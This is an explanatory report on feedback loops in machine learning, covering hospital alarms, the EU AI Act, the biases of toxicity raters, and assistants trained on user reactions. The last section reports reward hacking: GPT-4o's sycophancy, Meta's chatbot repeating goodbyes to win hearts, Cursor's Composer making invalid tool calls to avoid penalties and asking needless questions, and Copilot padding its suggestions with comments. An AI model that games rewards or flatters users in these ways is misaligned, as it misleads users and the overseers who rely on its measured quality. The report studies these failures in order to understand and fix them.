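Causal adjustment uses the alarms that staff did not act on. Suppose staff leave untreated a quarter of flagged patients with low blood pressure and half of those with normal blood pressure. Each untreated patient then counts four times in the first group and twice in the second. This is inverse propensity weighting again, except that the propensity is now the chance of going untreated.

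It works only if the records include everything that affected both the decision to treat and the outcome. If a nurse treats patients because they look ill, and nobody records how they look, the untreated patients will be healthier than treated patients with the same records, and the estimated risk will be too low. Weighting also can't help with patients whom staff always treat, just as it can't help with loan applicants whom every officer rejects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under a particular treatment, but these require either large, detailed trials or records that meet the same condition.

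The most direct solution is a comparison group that the alarm does not affect. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, the hospital hides the alarms for a random 100 of them, and about 15% of the other 900 deteriorate. If about 40 of the 100 patients with hidden alarms deteriorate, the hospital knows that the alarm works and can retrain the model on those 100 patients. If only 15 do, something else lowered the risk.

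### The cost of a hidden alarm

In this example, hiding 100 alarms leads to 25 deteriorations that the hospital could have prevented. A smaller comparison group would reduce both the harm and the precision. Hiding 20 alarms would lead to five preventable deteriorations on average. If eight of those 20 patients deteriorated, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, a range that only just excludes 15%.

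Having no comparison group can also harm patients. If faulty retraining switches off the alarm, 25 more patients deteriorate out of every 100 who would have been flagged, until somebody notices the fault. This is a good argument for hiding some alarms, but the patients whose alarms are hidden would bear the risk for the benefit of later patients. Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinics would not accept randomized predictions, even if they could solve the problem, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients inconsistently.

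Withholding an alarm is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether it helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test of whether a model is safe to use is a cluster randomized trial, in which only randomly chosen caregivers get access to it. Staff without access can still treat patients on their own judgement. A hospital that can't switch on the alarm everywhere at once could also choose at random which wards get it first, and compare them with the wards still waiting.

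Hospitals often run a silent trial before launch, in which the model makes predictions but staff don't see them. Nobody loses an alarm they would otherwise have had, and the model doesn't influence the outcomes. But a silent trial can't reveal a feedback loop, as Adam and colleagues note, and its data become less useful as patients and treatments change. Hiding an alarm is much harder to justify after a trial has shown that it saves lives. A hospital could hide alarms only for patients just above the threshold, for whom missing one is probably less dangerous, but it would then learn little about patients at greater risk.

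### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

European law has a rule on feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release, but it doesn't apply yet. Paragraph 4 of the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will influence future inputs, and to address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". It doesn't prescribe a particular method.

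This wording fits self-confirming false alarms better than alarms that prevent the outcomes they predict. In the ward example, the original prediction of 40% was correct, and the data became biased only when staff acted on that prediction. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it separately and release it as a new version. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15, but it interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, a hospital model that deteriorates through its own feedback loop could still fall short of the article's general robustness requirement.

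High-risk systems fall into two main groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, which would cover many hospital alarms. Neither annex lists ordinary search engines or video recommendations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and gave both groups later deadlines. The rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. According to a Mondaq commentary on the provisional deal, the 2028 date covers medical devices.

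Medical devices may not stay under the AI Act's full set of rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a section of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving medical devices to the same section, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

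Technical standards are supposed to give developers a recognized way to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

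## Toxicity classifiers trained on disputed judgements

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for insults, threats, hate speech and similar content, so that a website can hide a comment or send it to a human moderator. Developers train these classifiers on people's judgements of whether comments are toxic, and people often disagree. Developers have no independent fact to use instead, whereas a hospital can record whether a patient deteriorated.

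### How a comment gets its label

The process often starts when a user flags a comment. Moderators or paid raters then judge the flagged comments, usually along with others that developers picked by keyword or at random. Several raters judge each comment, and the developers merge their votes into one label, normally the majority's. The classifier learns from these labels, and its scores help determine which comments stay up and which ones people review. Human moderators can still have a large role after launch. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, in which 99.75% of more than two million removals of hate speech required a human moderator.

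Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But when groups of people hold different views, majority voting selects the view of the larger group.

Suppose 100 raters judge a post about a minority. Twenty belong to that minority, and 90% of them call the post toxic. Of the other 80, only 20% do. The post gets 18 + 16 = 34 votes for "toxic", so the majority label is "not toxic", and the training data don't show that nearly everyone in the targeted group disagreed. The targeted group would have to make up about 43% of the raters to change the result.

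With only five raters chosen at random, the post would still get the label "toxic" about 22% of the time. Hiring more raters makes the label more consistent, but only because the more common opinion then determines the label more often.

Merged labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that AUC on one toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test properly accounted for raters outside the majority.

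### Dialect and raters' attitudes

The best-known evidence that raters' judgements carry over into classifiers concerns African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared raters' labels with each tweet's dialect, estimated from its words, in two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely raters were to label it "offensive" in one collection (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

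These correlations alone don't show that the raters were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, and that search may have picked up different kinds of tweets in different dialects.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy was higher for African American English (94% against 88%). This was because raters had labelled the great majority of those tweets offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found racial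 bias in all of them.

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. They told some raters each tweet's likely dialect, asked others to consider the author's likely race, and gave a third group neither instruction. The third group judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33% among raters told the likely dialect and 30% among those asked to consider race. The tweets were the same, so the instructions must have caused the difference. The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate because, as the researchers note, some raters may have been trying not to seem prejudiced.

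In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly some of these beliefs correlated with ratings of how racist a post was.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
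| Thinks hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Opposes limits on offensive speech | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Politically conservative | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Measured by squared correlation, racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between raters on anti-Black posts, but less than 1% on posts in African American English. In a second study, however, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than other raters did.

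A rater's race mattered less than their attitudes. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point offensiveness scale, and white raters gave them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on posts in African American English, so hiring more Black raters might do little to correct the bias against the dialect.

### How much a rater's identity explains

Some newer studies also find that demographic traits explain little. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) used English and Spanish tweets, each judged sexist or not by six people. The raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the labels, while the tweets themselves accounted for most of it.

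*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, using more than 300 measures of the text and up to 19 facts about each rater. In two of the datasets, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. But some traits mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

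In another dataset, the clearest predictors were whether a rater was comfortable seeing the comment and whether they thought the platform should remove it. This is not very surprising, since wanting to remove a comment is close to calling it toxic.

A rater's identity can make little difference on average but a large difference on particular posts. If two groups differ by 70 percentage points on one post in ten and agree about the rest, the average gap is only seven points, but the choice of raters would determine the label on that one post. This fits an observation in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) that effects seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic posts.

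Members of a targeted group sometimes find content less toxic than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than group members to content targeting Asian people, but higher ratings to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A platform that relies on outsiders' ratings could therefore remove posts that the targeted group considers harmless.

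### What low agreement means

Developers commonly judge the quality of labels by how often raters agree. Raw agreement is misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often use kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone, and 74% of the time about whether it offended them personally. The kappas, for which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, were further apart, at 0.48 and 0.30. The second was lower because people mostly answered "no" to the personal question, which made chance agreement more likely. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 54% for the first question and 63% for the second.

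A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. They may have been careless, the question may have been vague, or they may hold different views, which is called label variation. Developers need to know the cause, because discarding careless answers improves a dataset, but discarding a minority's considered answers makes it less representative.

Careless raters tend to contradict themselves, so developers can detect them by showing the same comment twice. They can also include questions with obvious answers. Sap and colleagues used three such attention checks in their study of 641 raters.

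If the question is vague, a clearer version should reduce the disagreement. "Is this offensive?" could mean offensive to the rater or to anybody. In the 2019 experiment, raters who had no information about dialect or race judged tweets in African American English offensive to themselves 27% of the time and offensive to anybody 42.5% of the time. Raters who interpret the question differently can therefore disagree even if they have the same view of the tweet.

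Label variation often follows group membership. In the example with 100 raters, two members of the targeted group would agree 82% of the time, two raters outside it 68%, and one rater from each group only 26%. Carelessness equally common in both groups would not produce such a gap. Recorded traits don't explain all label variation, however, since people with the same age, gender and ethnicity can still have different values.

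A real pattern should also reappear with new raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly split one dataset's raters into two similar halves, analysed each separately, and found only about half of the effects in both. In another dataset, Hindu raters seemed to be more lenient about posts with slang and misspellings, but the researchers attributed this to which posts those raters happened to get. A developer who adjusted for every apparent group difference would therefore sometimes adjust for differences that arose by chance.

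### Stricter guidelines, vote shares and juries

Stricter guidelines are the natural remedy for a vague question. If a platform bans particular kinds of comment, it can ask raters whether a comment breaks the rules, and users can read the rules and appeal against a decision. Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, had inconsistent guidelines. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But its raters could call a comment toxic if it met only one of these two conditions.

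Guidelines can't settle disagreements about what the rule should be. Gordon and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about harassment would remain however clearly developers worded the task. Sap and colleagues (2021) also point out that some datasets are biased against African American English even though the raters had detailed definitions. The people who write strict guidelines decide whose view prevails, and the raters' agreement can hide the disagreement.

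Another option is to keep the whole distribution of votes and train the model to predict it. The example post would then get a score of 34% instead of the label "not toxic", and the platform could send disputed posts like it to a moderator. Hartmann and colleagues recommend scores like this, which reflect how much people agree.

Gordon and colleagues object that the distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. A post that 34% of every group calls toxic would get the same score as the example post. The score also depends on who the raters are. If the targeted group made up 5% of the raters instead of 20%, the example post would score 23.5%. With either score, the platform would still have to decide whether to remove the post.

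Gordon and colleagues propose jury learning, in which the operator chooses whose judgement counts. Their model predicts how each rater in the dataset would score a new comment. The operator sets the make-up of the jury, for example six women and six men. The system randomly picks raters who fit that description and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this with many such juries and takes the median of their averages.

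In the running example, a jury of 12 with six members of the targeted group would give an average of 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2 = 6.6 votes for "toxic", which is a majority. With five members the average would be 5.9, just short of a majority, so the operator's decision about a single seat would determine what happens to the post.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people as the original dataset implied. Their juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

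The case for jury learning is that every classifier favours somebody's judgement, and this method shows whose. Operators can also change the jury without collecting a new dataset, or use different juries for comments about religion and comments about politics. However, the 14% figure shows only that the choice of jury matters, not that the new decisions were better, and there is no agreed set of right answers to check them against.

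An operator could also choose jurors who are likely to give the answer it wants. Gordon and colleagues present the method as progress when the operator has good intentions. The model predicts the jurors' votes, and it has less data to learn from when few members of a group rated the original comments.

### When raters see the model's answer first

To reduce costs, developers can have a model suggest labels and ask people to check them. The model's suggestions can then influence the data used to train or test the next model, even though a person approved every label.

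*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 410 raters. In the main part, five raters labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 40%. When raters saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how they were displayed. The suggestions didn't save time.

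The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from raters who had worked without help and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen the model's suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Raters found 19 excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, compared with only four without the suggestions.

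Some of these changes may have been improvements, if GPT-4 identified themes that people had missed. But a developer who has only the assisted labels can't tell improvements from copied mistakes, and high agreement between raters doesn't help. If the model suggests "not toxic" for the example post, and half of the people who would have called it toxic accept the suggestion, the "toxic" share falls from 34% to 17%. The chance that two random raters agree then rises from 55% to 72%, so the labels look more reliable.

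People also accept wrong suggestions when the question has a factual answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures from company reports. The researchers told participants the figures came from an AI, but had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Participants also rejected fewer figures if they had to correct the ones they rejected, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

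There is less evidence about toxicity judgements. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged conversations between humans and chatbots, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority label from a larger pool of raters. Participants were right 49.8% of the time without a model's prediction and 48.2% with one, although the prediction was the most informative help offered. This suggests they didn't simply copy it. But the study measured accuracy, not how far people's answers moved towards the prediction. All participants also saw the verdict of one demographic group, which may have influenced them.

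A platform can measure how suggestions affect its own raters by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of comments. It can then test the classifier using only the labels from that sample. Hiding suggestions is much easier to justify than hiding a hospital alarm, since the main drawback is some extra work.

### Selective and coordinated flags

Flags affect which comments reach the raters, but in 2023 only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across, according to a finding by the UK communications regulator Ofcom cited in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025). The paper also describes preliminary evidence that group identity and political beliefs affect what people flag. A missing flag is therefore as ambiguous as a missing click, because people who saw a comment and objected to it may not have reported it.

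People can also flag others maliciously. In interviews for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), one user described friends and colleagues whose accounts were suspended after hateful people all reported them for spam or other invented offences. In a survey for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents asked platforms to prevent malicious flagging.

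Suppose 1,000 people see a threatening post, 200 object to it, and 40 of those report it. If 50 people agree to report a harmless post, it gets 50 flags, and a model trained on flag counts would treat it as worse than the threatening one. Dividing flags by views would correct for how many people saw each post, but it wouldn't reveal that the 50 flags were coordinated.

Flags can still be useful evidence. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of flags on Yahoo Answers with the number that the site had validated. The two were highly correlated, which suggests that most users were not abusing the flagging system, even though they faced no penalty for false reports. This is an old result from one question-and-answer site and may not apply to political arguments on a large social network.

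A platform can reduce both problems by treating a flag as a reason to review a comment rather than as a label. It can also send raters a random sample of unflagged comments, since it stores every comment.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, which launched in 2017, will shut down on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to a replacement. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it in their comment systems.

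Researchers also relied heavily on Perspective, despite its known biases. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that it gave a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to an equivalent sentence in African American English that speakers of the dialect don't consider toxic. In their 2021 paper, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs somewhat better than those of other participants, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.056). Outsiders can't trace such biases to their source, because Jigsaw didn't document who Perspective's raters were or how they had labelled the comments.

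Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that Jigsaw had retrained it without publishing version numbers or a record of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity test.

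Perspective also became part of a feedback loop in research. Researchers used its scores as training labels for new models and then used Perspective to grade those models, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would score better by repeating them.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can study it after the shutdown. They found no replacement with both proper version records and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on datasets released by Jigsaw, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Newer models such as Llama Guard take a written policy along with the text, so each operator can supply its own definition of what to block.

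## Chat and coding assistants trained on their users' reactions

A chat or coding assistant writes something new for the person who will react to it, whereas a search engine or video feed can only rank and select what other people have made. Training an assistant on users' reactions can therefore change both what it says and how it says it. If users reward flattery or a warm goodbye, the assistant can produce more of both. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose.

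OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, have described what happened when they trained live products on their users' reactions. Their accounts contain evidence that outsiders can't collect, but the companies decided what to publish.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, over two days, starting on Thursday, 24 April 2025. By Sunday, the company could see a problem with the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about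 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory.

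OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the company thought these ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

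Changes that seem harmless can combine to favor flattery. Suppose an honest reply to someone's business plan scores 0.20 points more than a flattering one, and three separate changes each raise the flattering reply's score by 0.08. With any one or two of the changes, the honest reply still scores higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, and none of them would be the sole cause.

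OpenAI has not published a measure of how much each change contributed. To find out, it would have to train and compare versions with different combinations of the changes, and three changes allow eight combinations. The update may also have worsened an existing problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a republished New York Times report, describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, before the April update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

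Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions, including some about its behaviour, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the new model.

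The A/B test had the same weakness as the research that used Perspective's scores both to train models and to grade them. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so users were likely to rate it well even if flattery was the reason. A larger test would have made the company more confident but would not have corrected the error.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The Decoder, summarizing the New York Times' reporting, gives a stronger account, in which a version called "HH" internally became the favourite because users returned more often, while the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

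The company promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests and hands-on testing should help most, because they don't depend on whether users liked a reply.

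OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less reassuring. It may reduce the influence of users' momentary pleasure, but someone who depends on a flattering chatbot could stay satisfied with it for months.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Unlike OpenAI, Meta published this kind of comparison. Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In all three, the weight was 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

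| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. Per million replies, the baseline version would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The increase for the moderate version is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person can send many.

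Helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Meta trained the helpfulness model on pairs of replies, so the difference between two scores corresponds to the chance that an expert annotator would prefer one reply to the other. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which corresponds to an annotator preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline, which corresponds to about 52%.

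The chatbot said goodbye more often because users tended to add a heart as a goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned to give farewells high scores, and the chatbot learned to produce them. But saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation better. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye when a user had only typed gibberish, and then again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

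Farewells were the most visible exploit, but they probably explain little of the increase in hearts. Per million replies, "bye" appeared about 20,800 more times in the aggressive version's output than in the baseline's. If each of these replies had a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of the usual 0.1%, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. This estimate leaves out farewells that don't contain the word "bye".

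Han and colleagues think hearts increased mainly because the tone was more cheerful. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so they considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

That same reward model predicted well how many hearts a new version would get. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta had not directly trained to attract hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. A reward model can therefore predict user feedback accurately and still be a poor guide to reply quality.

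The simplest remedy is to give hearts less weight. Unlike the aggressive version, the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes, but it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the natural end of a conversation, but not in reply to a question.

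### Meta's later chatbots

Meta became more cautious about user reactions in another product, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. They tried predicting several reactions, including whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

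- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs up only to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore score well by recognizing the topic instead of judging the reply.
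- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can influence the predicted reaction more than the latest reply does.

Meta therefore based the main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of replies. It used predictions of users' thumbs ratings and further messages only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training.

Annotators' judgements can also become a poor guide when a model is optimised too strongly for a high score. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now tries to keep the first model's rate near 60% and below 65%,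 and treats a large gap between the two reward models' results as a warning. These limits come from only a few releases, so they may not suit other products.

Nie and colleagues also found that a habit can become more common without being rewarded. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. To stop this, Meta had to clean up both the rewards and the conversations it used as prompts.

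Meta used the live test, which measured engagement, to judge whether each version succeeded. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public had higher engagement than their predecessors. Meta also monitored safety, needless refusals and preachy language, and it counted a rise in the share of replies with positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60%, as an improvement. A version that kept people chatting by flattering them could have done well on most of these measures.

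### Cursor's retraining on accepted and kept code

Programmers can test an assistant's output by running it, so their reactions should be better evidence of quality than a heart reaction. Cursor uses these reactions in two products. Cursor Tab suggests changes as the user types, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. Composer is an agent, a model that carries out a request by reading files, running commands and editing code.

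In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains Tab on more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

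The expected reward for showing a suggestion is above zero only if the chance of acceptance is more than 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when it predicts a lower chance. Cursor released a new version and collected the data for the next training step every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would accept about 303 of the 790 that the new model would make in the same situations, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Most of the gain therefore came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

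This makes the editor less distracting, but it also creates selective labels. When Tab shows nothing, Cursor doesn't learn whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. The training method relies on some randomness in the model's behavior, which works like exploration traffic. But if the model almost never makes suggestions in a certain situation, Cursor gets little feedback to show whether they have become useful there.

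In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer in a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. If the new version shows no significant decline on a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the model Cursor is training or a very recent version of it.

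In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. According to Daily Dose of DS, Composer's rewards depend partly on whether users keep its edits and whether they send dissatisfied follow-ups. The first two results therefore show that training improved the measures used as rewards, but they aren't independent evidence that the code was better.

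Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions it uses to edit files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a kept edit scores 1 point, a rejected edit scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. Attempting the edit would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while an invalid call would remove the example from the training data and avoid any penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also scores −1, attempting the edit becomes the better choice.

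In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because users do want questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking once a request was clear, and without a change, the rate of edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring that rate and changed the reward to stabilize it, but did not publish the new formula.

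Tab's reward also gives zero points for doing nothing. This works as intended because making no suggestion is often best while someone is typing. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug expects it to act, so the same rule can be exploitable in an agent's reward.

### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a company trains a model on live use, but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulated task, a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, and their complaints alert the company to the exploit.

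The two exploits in Composer support this argument only in part. Users whose requests ended in a broken tool call had reason to be annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Cursor's engineers discovered the problem of needless questions by watching the edit rate. Both exploits worked because of how Cursor had turned users' behaviour into a score, whether or not users were satisfied. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this risk when they write that a model can exploit every stage from data collection to reward calculation.

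They also say that a higher reward leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". At OpenAI and Meta, many users did want more of the responses they got, at least when they rated them. Users who like being flattered have no reason to report it as a bug. Still, user feedback was one of the signals that helped OpenAI recognize its mistake within days of the full release, so live use can expose problems that earlier tests didn't cover.

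Programmers can tell that an answer is bad more easily than people who ask a chatbot for personal advice, because faulty code often produces an error. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor uses a language model to judge whether users' follow-up messages express satisfaction. The company treats a pasted error report as reliable evidence that the agent failed, and a move to the next feature as a strong sign that it succeeded.

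The first inference is safer than the second. Someone who moves on has not yet noticed a problem, but the code could contain a security flaw that nobody discovers for months. Even if a user finds a fault after one week, a company that retrains every five hours could have released more than 30 new versions of its model by then.

Simulated tasks have their own problems. For Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working software, asked the model to rebuild them, and checked the results with automatic tests. It reported that creating such tasks at scale could cause unexpected reward hacking. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, an early version of its Copilot code-completion model trained with reinforcement learning favoured long suggestions and padded them with comments. GitHub then penalized unnecessary commentary.

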